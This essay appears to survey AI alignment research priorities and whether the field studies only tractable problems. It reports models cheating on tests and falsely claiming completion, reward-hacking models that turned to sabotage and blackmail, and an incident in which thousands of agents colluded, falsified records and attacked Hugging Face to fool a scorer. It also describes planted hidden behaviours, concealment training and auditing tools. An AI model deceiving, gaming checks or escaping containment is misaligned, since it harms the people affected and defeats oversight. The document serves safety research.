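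That last step causes trouble for experimenters as well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares alignment with older sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their errors less well. In alignment, the most important error is releasing a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe, and researchers may not get a chance to correct it. They therefore test substitutes, such as a model's honesty in an evaluation, and then judge what the results imply for a more capable system.

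An experiment checks what today's model did, but it can't fully check the inference from that result to a future system. Researchers can also get plenty of feedback about the wrong thing, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with its sparse autoencoders. The feedback argument is therefore a good reason to prefer experiment when theorists and experimenters are asking the same question, but it isn't a basis for choosing which question to ask.

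### Handing over the hard part

The most developed of the four arguments is that work on near-term AI will produce systems that can solve the harder problems. OpenAI's Superalignment team pursued this approach before it collapsed, according to Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Wentworth lists this hope among the excuses of people who flinch from the harder problems.

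Carlsmith makes the fullest recent case. He proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does every task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people may be able to do it even if they can't build the superintelligence. AI companies already expect to make AI more capable in a similar way, by automating their research step by step. Humans could keep checking the AI's work.

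Tractable research matters to this plan because Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the helper won't require a major conceptual advance. He thinks it will mainly take far more of the experimental work researchers already do. They would automate that work first, since its results are easiest to check, and then use the automated researchers to find ways to check the rest. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce them.

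The plan assumes that AIs able to help with alignment research will arrive before AIs that people cannot control. Carlsmith thinks they probably will, because an AI capable of taking control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, which it would eventually need itself. But a system might be good enough at hacking and persuasion to escape while still mediocre at alignment research, and leave its own alignment problem for later. The period in which helpers are both good enough and safe might also be very short. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the helpers' good behaviour could fail just as their abilities became useful. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, which works if developers can tell when they have reached that level and are willing to stop there.

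Bowkis and colleagues argue that the handover could fail even if it happens in time and the helpers have no hidden aims. People would train the helpers on human approval, so the mistakes that survive would tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Helpers may also make errors that no person would make. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These errors are fairly easy to catch today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as the tasks get harder.

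Correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of study and a scheming one passes half the time. Ten passes in ten independent studies favour the safe model by 1,024 to 1. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every time, the ten passes favour the safe model by only about 10 to 1. AI helpers with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and they could produce hundreds of studies before anyone noticed the mistake.

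Carlsmith accepts some of this. He says that combining evidence into a risk assessment is partly conceptual work, and that there might not be a second attempt if that work is flawed. He and his critics also want much the same experiments next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether some method lets beginners judge tasks that otherwise only experts can judge. These projects are tractable and among the few whose results would change how much anyone should trust the handover.

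Developers have already started automating the kind of alignment work that Carlsmith expects to be easiest to automate, which is improving scores on existing tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working on such tests had found ways to reduce ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a 2026 post, warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if the approach suddenly fails.

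### The deadline

The critic who expected the field to solve the real problems eventually by working outward from the easy ones thought this would happen even if every computer disappeared. He gave two reasons for not relying on it, which were the deadline and the need to understand aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. The second reason means the work will take longer, but that does no harm unless time runs out, so his objection to tractable work depends on the deadline.

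Without a deadline, the arguments for working on tractable problems first would be hard to resist. Researchers could wait until they saw a way to attack the hardest problems, as Einstein did, and they would have decades to find out whether today's toy problems led anywhere. Experiments would eventually contradict mistaken theories. With a deadline, even a sound approach can come too late.

A deadline counts against starting with tractable problems only if it leaves enough time for a direct attack on the hard problems but not for the slower route. Suppose that working outward from easy problems would take 30 years and almost certainly succeed, while a direct attack would take 15 years and succeed one time in five. With 40 years left, the field should work outward, and with 20 it should attack directly. With five, neither approach would finish in time, and the useful work is whatever makes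 the next few generations of AI safer or gives people more time.

The handover is an attempt to shorten the 30 years. But the same AI labour can speed up the development of more capable AI, which brings the deadline closer. If the field needs 30 years and has 10, and AI agents make both kinds of research ten times as fast, it needs three years and has one. Simon Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, expects capabilities to speed up more than alignment, which would make the shortfall worse. One reason, given in a comment on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that developers can judge capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and may not get a second chance.

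Carlsmith answers that developers must hold back on capabilities and devote enough computing power, staff and money to safety. If they do, the handover could make a hopeless schedule feasible. Whether they will depends on companies and governments, and progress on tractable alignment problems won't settle it.

A short deadline also reduces the number of easy problems worth solving, because a result that takes twenty years to become useful doesn't help someone who has five. Within five years, the strongest case is for work that helps people check research done by AIs. Raising a model's score on an existing test is a weaker choice for a human researcher if Anthropic's agents can already do it better. If AI agents successfully take over tractable work, some of the people now doing it would have a reason to move to other problems.

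## Can artificial test cases make the hard problems easier to study?

Deception and loss of control are hard to study partly because researchers have so few clear examples. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as a model that performs well in training so that it can pursue a different goal once it is in use. They proposed building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show these failures. The value of a model organism depends on how much it helps researchers understand the failures they are worried about.

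The plan was to demonstrate the parts of a failure separately and then combine them. For example, if a model did not know enough about its own situation to behave deceptively, researchers could put the missing information in its prompt. The more help a model needed, the further away the natural failure probably was. An experiment that gave a lot of help would show only that a behaviour was possible, while one that gave almost none would show how likely the behaviour was to arise even when developers were trying to prevent it.

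Testing remedies on these models could also suggest how likely a failure is. If researchers had built many models that behaved well in training and badly afterwards, and ordinary safety training had cured them all, Hubinger and colleagues would have counted that as evidence that the failure was unlikely in practice. They already had hints that safety training would not cure them all, and in January 2024 *Sleeper Agents* described models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through it. This suggests that standard training might not remove such a flaw, but it doesn't show how often one would arise. A commenter on the 2023 post had objected that experiments in which researchers spoon-feed the model aren't very informative about what it would do unaided.

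*Model Organisms of Misalignment* also recommended the work as fun and fast, since "it can just take a day to make a new demo". That could attract researchers who want quick results. Another commenter noted that frightening demonstrations might be easier to produce than examples that help align a much more capable system. The work was still uncommon at conferences in 2025, when Silva and Oduro counted only three papers on it.

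### Auditing planted flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective related to reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. They asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three succeeded. Each team can do this search only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, so they could repeat the search as often as they liked.

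AuditBench is a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The versions combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is making up citations on AI safety. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown it. When a prompt told a model trained on the documents that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as they described.

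At this stage, many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked. The researchers used an automated system to elicit these answers, and had another model rewrite them to leave out anything revealing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, and others with a method that also penalised the original answers. The penalty made the behaviour harder to uncover by questioning.

The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that at least one described the hidden behaviour. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool, so every figure in the table comes from 896 attempts.

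| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations staged by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
| Many replies that the target had to begin with words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the target writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many samples of the target continuing plain text | 58.0% |

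The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. They use a second model to write varied prompts, something the investigator rarely did on its own. In one case, the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator had rarely found the behaviour by chat alone, but this gave it the clue it needed in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model.

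Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped less than the text tools. Sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed Google DeepMind's team, helped the investigator find one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. But with two of the text tools, it found the bias 15 times. The honesty vector did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these.

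How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with models that had learned from documents and were not penalised for revealing answers, but 22 per cent of the time with models that had learned from conversations and were penalised. In the harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use internal activity raised success from 40 to 47 per cent in the easier group but lowered it by nearly 4 points in the harder one. A laboratory that built only one of these groups could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future frontier model, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

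### Traces left by the planting

Planting a flaw in a model may itself make it easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after training on a single narrow subject. They recorded this activity while the models read the first few words of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to that subject, and averaged the difference.

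The average difference revealed what the training had been about. When the researchers translated it into words, many were relevant to the subject. When they added it to a model's activity, the model wrote text like its training material. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with investment tips, beginning "Triple the risk". An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of 33 planted models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the internal activity did so for 39 per cent.

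Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because every training example shares a subject, so a model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time. When they removed this pattern, the models did worse on the planted material, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few traces or none. A tool that depends on such traces could therefore detect planted goals very well but miss a goal that a model picked up during months of varied training.

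The researchers could weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated document for every ten planted ones made a large difference, and with equal numbers, the agents' average score for identifying the subject fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But the mixture also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one model, so someone building a test case may have to choose between a strong flaw and a realistic one. Minder and colleagues can't rule out other artefacts that nobody has looked for.

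### A flaw that nobody trained in directly

A more realistic approach is to let one fault develop and see whether others follow. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models invented documents about reward hacking, then trained them on coding exercises from the company's real training programme. The models learned to cheat on the exercises, and then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, which nobody had trained them to do. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment.

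In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model with a much simpler design. They collected 103 coding problems, gave them incorrect tests, and hinted at two ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They scored each trained model by averaging ten measures of misbehaviour. Eight came from Petri's staged conversations, and the other two from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that never did.

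Inoculation prompting, a remedy from the Anthropic study, also worked. Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still cheated, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the same message before the coding exercises, using about 56,000 invented documents. This seemed to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after the exercises, the four models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than all five that had not seen the documents. If the documents made no difference, all four would score worse than all five only once in 126 times.

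The documents did influence later behaviour as intended when they linked reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it before. Jose and Stastny conclude that this method can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one. Half of the AuditBench models also acquired their behaviour from invented documents. Such a model may answer every question as if it held a belief, yet respond to further training differently from a model that acquired the belief naturally. This is a bigger problem for testing remedies that involve training than for testing ways to detect a flaw.

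Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied open models at AISI and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. One of them agreed, in reply to a comment, that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to say much about that result. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 forum post, describes models that learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. Conflicting results like these could help fill in the chart Hubinger and colleagues wanted, showing which training conditions produce misalignment.

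Researchers can also plant beliefs to measure a tendency that a model already has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses invented documents to give models contrasting beliefs and measure how much the models seek reward. This avoids planting the flaw itself, but the measurement still depends on how deeply the models absorb the beliefs.

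### Lessons from talking apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tried to teach apes to use sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and people thought apes might be able to form phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace had shared the excitement, but when he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, he found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that research on scheming by AI systems is repeating these mistakes.

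In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this may show only that models follow instructions. They make a similar point about models told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose might make a model waver in the same way, without suggesting that it was dangerous.

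They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm, since a model can play many roles and may have no settled identity. They say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. They acknowledge that some researchers already use control conditions and publish their data.

These criticisms are strongest against claims about how often models scheme on their own. They matter less when researchers plant a flaw to test a detector, because the researchers already know the flaw is there. For example, the study in which models gave wrong answers on request is poor evidence that models hide their abilities, but it can still show that a standard test would miss hidden abilities.

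Jose and Stastny's study meets several of the demands. They trained control models on the exercises with the loopholes removed, and they repeated each condition four or five times. Their blackmail scenario is the kind of contrived story that Summerfield and colleagues distrust, and models trained on the documents already did badly on it before learning to cheat. But when Jose and Stastny left out that scenario, training on the documents still made the final result worse.

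### What automated researchers can score

AI agents can now try hundreds of remedies for a flaw in the time a person needs to test a few. In their August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of ten alignment failures to five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods for a small open model, tested them, and shared their results. The main score was the proportion of the gap a method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, so raising a benchmark score from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them.

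Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. They also found that starting agents from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

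The claim that the remedies left the models' abilities intact also needs qualifying. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on abilities rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate decline.

The study mostly shows automation helping with problems that researchers could already study. Chen and colleagues chose failures that had public benchmarks, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. The agents also tended to follow the existing literature. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach. When the researchers required more novel methods for two of the failures, the agents' scores held up or improved, but results in staged conversations were better for one failure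 and worse for the other. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

In a later part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers scored the results with Petri instead of public benchmarks. The alignment score reached 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Agents may be able to work on a system somewhat more capable than themselves, though they still needed a score.

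Automation could indirectly help neglected problems get studied, because agents could start on one as soon as it had a good test case. But a misleading test case would do more damage than it would without automation. If a planted flaw leaves an artificial trace, agents making hundreds of attempts could find a remedy that removes the trace but wouldn't fix a real flaw. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, which is a reason to build several different test cases for each problem.

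### When a test case predicts the real flaw

A test case is useful only if results on it predict results on the real flaw. Suppose half of all proposed auditing tools would find a hidden goal that arose naturally. Suppose also that, on an easy planted goal, these tools succeed 95 per cent of the time and the other tools succeed 60 per cent of the time. A success then raises the chance that a tool works on natural goals only from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. If the planted goal were realistic enough that the other tools succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, a success would raise the chance to 90 per cent.

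An easy test case can therefore rule out bad tools without identifying good ones. The investigator's 87 per cent success at getting some document-trained models to continue plain text may be weak evidence about other models, because the document-trained ones had learned the behaviour from plain text. The poor results for sparse autoencoders, even on the easier models, are more informative, although a more capable investigator might have made better use of the autoencoders.

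Real failures provide a check on artificial tests. In 2026, after investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. A test modelled on a real failure is more likely to predict that failure than one researchers imagined, but Anthropic could build this one only after the incidents.

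## How would one show that a streetlight effect exists?

Researchers can use real failures to check artificial test cases, and a critic could also use them to check where a whole field has been looking. To do this, the critic first has to know what would count as proof. A streetlight effect depends on what the next project would be worth elsewhere, so the critic has to compare research that people did with research that nobody started.

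### Why paper counts are not enough

The concentration Silva and Oduro found at conferences is a mistake only if one more project on a neglected topic would be worth more than one more on a popular topic. Their counts can't show whether it would. A field that divides its work evenly among ten topics can also be searching in the wrong place, if those topics are the ten easiest.

How concentrated a field looks also depends on how one divides it into topics. Silva and Oduro treat interpretability as one topic with 761 papers. If they had split it into ten equal parts, each would have had about 76 papers, fewer than they found on scalable oversight, and none would have looked crowded.

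### What a demonstration needs

A convincing case would need four things:

- a list of problems fixed before anyone counts the work on them;
- a measure of effort that includes unpublished work and work inside companies;
- a rating of each problem's importance that does not depend on its popularity;
- an estimate of each problem's tractability.

The list of problems has to come before the counts, because a critic who has seen the counts can always find an empty area and call it a neglected problem. Silva and Oduro took their 19 safety topics from published research agendas, so their list could not include a problem that those agendas left out. Reward hacking, for example, has no topic of its own. O'Brien and colleagues refined their list of 105 research areas with about 15 experts, and survey respondents still suggested 16 more.

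A list of harms avoids some of this trouble, because people can name a danger before anyone does research on it. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from discrimination to weapons. One risk includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as they hand decisions to AI, which is close to the deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard think researchers neglect.

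Effort is the hardest of the four to measure. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a trained model by optimising its output. Silva and Oduro found a smaller number of conference papers on alignment training, 398 over six years. Arb also lists Redwood Research, AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control, although the conferences accepted only two papers mainly about it.

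But Arb's reviewers use only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so their estimate of effort has a streetlight problem too. Expensive work may also never become a conference paper. Three people used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to look into an incident at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AI companies could supply much better figures by reporting how many staff and how much computing power they give to each safety problem.

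Ratings of importance are easier to collect, but they tend to reflect what the raters already work on. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 53 experts rated only fields they knew, and 52 of them found at least one area both important and tractable. The answers were anonymous, so the team could not check whether people favoured their own research.

MIT's panel avoided this bias because it rated harms instead of research topics. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as they do now. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. These judgements could still reflect what was in the news. Severity also differs from importance, which is the amount of risk that a solution would remove.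 One expert thought concentrated power was especially hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

The panel also judged the same risks on the assumption that organisations would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five of the risks then stayed above 10 per cent. The drop is closer to a measure of importance, but it reflects what precautions of that kind could achieve, and a researcher needs to know what new work would add.

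A critic who ignores tractability can mistake good choices for a streetlight effect. The security company Irregular ranked AI security priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and reported in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* that many of the most important were also among the hardest to carry out. In a field like that, even perfect planners might assign few people to some of the most important problems. O'Brien and colleagues found eight research areas, most of them in security engineering, that experts considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. These are opinions about what money would achieve, and nobody seems to have compared them with what funded projects later achieved.

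| Source | List fixed in advance | Effort beyond papers | Importance apart from popularity | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Yes, from existing agendas | No | No | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Yes, with gaps | No | Partly | Yes, as opinion |
| Arb Research | No | Partly | No | No |
| MIT | Yes, for harms | No | Mostly, but for severity | No |

Combining these sources would not fill the gaps, because each uses its own categories. MIT's "dangerous capabilities" category, for example, could match control, tests for scheming or tests for weapons knowledge on a list of research topics, and the choice would change how neglected the risk appears.

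### Four explanations for the same counts

Suppose a field publishes hundreds of papers on one topic and two on another that experts consider more important. A streetlight effect would explain this, but so would three other things, and each explanation predicts something different about evidence other than paper counts.

| Explanation | Researchers' private views | Unpublished and company work | What happens when a problem becomes easier to study |
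|---|---|---|---|
| Streetlight effect | Many think another problem would be a better use of their next year | About as concentrated as the papers | People crowd in and stay after the work stops being worthwhile |
| Correct choice by tractability | Many think another problem matters more, but that they would achieve more on their own | About as concentrated as the papers | People move in while the work is worthwhile, then leave |
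| Different beliefs about risk | Most think their own problem is the one that matters | Concentrated wherever the people doing it see the danger | Few move unless their beliefs change |
| A filter on publication | No particular mismatch | Much more work on the neglected topic | Total effort changes more than the conference papers show |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Arb's list of control research suggests that a filter explains part of the shortage of control papers. Different beliefs probably explain part of the interest in iterative alignment. Arb summarises the case for that work as a series of assumptions, including that language models don't seem very dangerous and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Someone who accepts those assumptions has a good reason to work on iterative alignment, whether or not it is also convenient.

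### Asking researchers in private

The most direct design is to compare what researchers believe with what they do. Each researcher would receive the fixed list of problems and privately estimate, for each one, how much risk solving it would remove and how likely they would be to make real progress on it in a year of work. They would say what they are working on only after giving these estimates.

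Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher who studies jailbreaks thinks solving them would remove 1 per cent of the risk from AI, and that she has a 10 per cent chance of real progress in a year. She thinks solving control would remove 5 per cent. If she gives herself a 4 per cent chance of progress on control, it is twice as valuable as her current project by her own estimates. If she gives herself a 1 per cent chance, jailbreaks are twice as valuable, and she has chosen well. Control is the more important problem in both cases, so comparing importance alone would not show whether she has chosen well.

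To find the cause of a mismatch, one could also ask the researcher what she would work on if she had a salary for five years and no need to publish. If her answer differed from her current work, that would suggest the cause was grants and careers, which some junior researchers blamed in the comments on Wentworth's post.

This design would miss the people Wentworth worries about most. Carol, who flinched from her hard problem and then found reasons for the easier one, would sincerely rate the easier one highly and appear in the results as someone with different beliefs about risk. Researchers could partly solve this by questioning newcomers before they choose a topic and again two years later. If people came to rate the topic they ended up with more highly, some of the change would probably be rationalisation, though some might reflect what they had learned on the job.

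No published study of AI safety seems to have compared researchers' ratings with their own projects. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* comes closest, reporting a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least about theory. They also doubted that current research covers the range of possible approaches or is on track to solve alignment.

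AE Studio also asked its respondents to guess what the community as a whole thought, and their guesses were accurate. This is evidence against one version of the streetlight story, in which most people privately prefer neglected problems but believe they are alone. The question can reveal this kind of misjudgment, as it did in a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists. They expected their community to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but its members preferred global health and animal welfare.

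But the researchers rated how *promising* each kind of work was, which mixes importance with tractability, and their ratings were compared with their colleagues' opinions instead of their own projects. They had also volunteered after seeing forum posts. One reader suspected that this attracted mostly junior people, although 18 per cent of the researchers said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

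O'Brien and colleagues want a future version of their survey to record each respondent's area of expertise, which would show whether experts overrate their own fields. If the survey also asked about current projects, it could test for a mismatch between the research people rate highly and the research they do.

### Watching a problem become easier to study

Another design uses a sudden change that makes one topic easier to study but not a similar one, such as the release of an open model or a free software tool. If ease drives researchers' choices, work on the first topic should then grow faster than work on the second. The second topic gives an estimate of how much the first would have grown anyway, which matters because the field's yearly output rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, by Silva and Oduro's count.

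Suppose a company releases an open model that makes topic A easier to study, while topic B still requires access that few people have. Experts then judge whether each paper was useful, without knowing when it appeared or why they are being asked.

| Invented example | Year before release | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on topic A (made easier) | 20 | 100 |
| Useful papers on topic A | 6 | 15 |
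| Papers on topic B (unaffected) | 20 | 40 |
| Useful papers on topic B | 5 | 10 |

Topic B doubled, so without the release topic A would probably have grown to about 40 papers, and the release accounts for the other 60. That alone would show only that researchers move towards easier work, which they should if the new model lets them learn more. The usefulness ratings help show whether too many of them moved. If the share of useful papers on topic A had stayed at 30 per cent, 40 papers would have included 12 useful ones. The 100 actual papers included 15, so the 60 extra papers added only three useful ones, or one in 20, compared with one in four on topic B. This field would therefore have a streetlight effect, as long as useful papers on the two topics matter about equally.

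If the 60 extra papers had included 15 or more useful ones, the same rush into topic A would have been a sensible response to a better tool. How much useful work the rush displaced also depends on who wrote the papers. People who left topic B to write them gave up useful work there, but newcomers who would otherwise have worked outside AI safety may not have given up any work relevant to it.

The example assumes that the two topics would have grown at the same rate without the release. Researchers could check this assumption against earlier years, and they should choose the topics before looking at the results. People who switch from B to A because of the release also distort the comparison. If ten papers moved from B to A, B would have reached 50 without the release, the expected figure for A would also be 50, and the release would account for 50 papers instead of 60.

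A good test also needs a tool that was not released because the topic was already popular. Gene researchers had trouble meeting this condition with ready-made DNA. The spread of chatbots is also a poor test for AI safety, because it made attacks more important as well as easier to study. Silva and Oduro also have no unaffected topic for comparison. They plan to release their labelled papers, which would give someone the yearly counts for a proper test.

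### Checking against what went wrong

In an outcome test, one waits for real failures and then checks how much attention researchers had paid to that kind of failure beforehand. If serious incidents keep coming from problems that few people studied, the field has probably been focusing on the wrong problems. The test relies on actual failures, rather than expert opinion, to show which problems matter.

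Comparing research effort with recorded incidents has a flaw that more data would not remove. Successful research prevents failures, so if a field stopped every jailbreak, its work on jailbreaks would look wasted because there would be no incidents. The test also provides no information about catastrophes that have not happened yet, the kind most alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how the test might work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's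 automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

How much attention this failure had already received depends on what kind of failure it was. METR found that nine of the 30 agents it sampled had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which suggests a failure of multi-agent safety. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated had falsified passages, which suggests deception. The agents were also cheating on a test, which is reward hacking.

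| What the incident mainly was | Nearest topic in Silva and Oduro's count | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of 2,182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinating with each other | Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Agents falsifying their own records | Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Developers failing to contain their agents | Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Agents cheating to get a passing score | Probably alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |

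Under three of the four readings, the incident looks like a failure that researchers had neglected, but under the fourth it falls within one of their most popular subjects. METR's proposals for further work don't settle which reading is right. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded, whether an agent tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR also warns that its analysis relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and that its data missed a small part of the activity.

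Some evidence predates the incident, so the incident could not have influenced it. In a survey that O'Brien and colleagues ran in the winter of 2024–25, experts gave multi-agent security an average of 4.57 out of 5 for importance, and it came eighth of the 76 ranked topics. All the other multi-agent topics were in the top 30. Keeping computing environments isolated also scored 4.57 for importance, but only 3.43 for tractability. Only seven experts rated each topic.

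### Why one incident is weak evidence

People choose a case like this after the fact, because it was dramatic and because it seems to fit a neglected topic. An incident caused by a simple jailbreak would have involved a topic with 422 papers, and fewer people would have proposed it as a test of streetlighting.

Chance could easily produce the same result. Of Silva and Oduro's 19 topics, 11 have less than 1 per cent of the papers each, so an incident assigned to a topic at random would land on one of these 58 per cent of the time. The chance is higher if someone can choose among several descriptions of the incident. If three topics drawn at random all fitted, the chance that at least one had less than 1 per cent of the papers would be 94 per cent.

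Suppose that in a field with a streetlight effect, 80 per cent of incidents would fall on the 11 neglected topics. A single incident on one of them would raise the probability of a streetlight effect only from 50 to 58 per cent. If 16 of 20 incidents fell on them, the evidence would favour a streetlight effect over a random spread of incidents by about nine to one.

Hindsight also makes a failure seem easier to foresee than it was. One of the investigators wrote a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle describes the incident as a major warning shot. If someone who studies these risks professionally was surprised, it is hard to fault a student who chose a different topic in 2022. The survey ratings show that some experts expected trouble from groups of agents, but that is much less specific than predicting an attack on another company.

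In a better outcome test, researchers would begin before any incidents happened by publishing the list of topics, the effort going to each, and the rules for classifying failures. They would then record every incident above a stated size, including those on popular topics, and have people who do not know the effort figures classify them. The 2025 ranking by O'Brien and colleagues could serve as the forecast, since nobody can now adjust it to fit later incidents.
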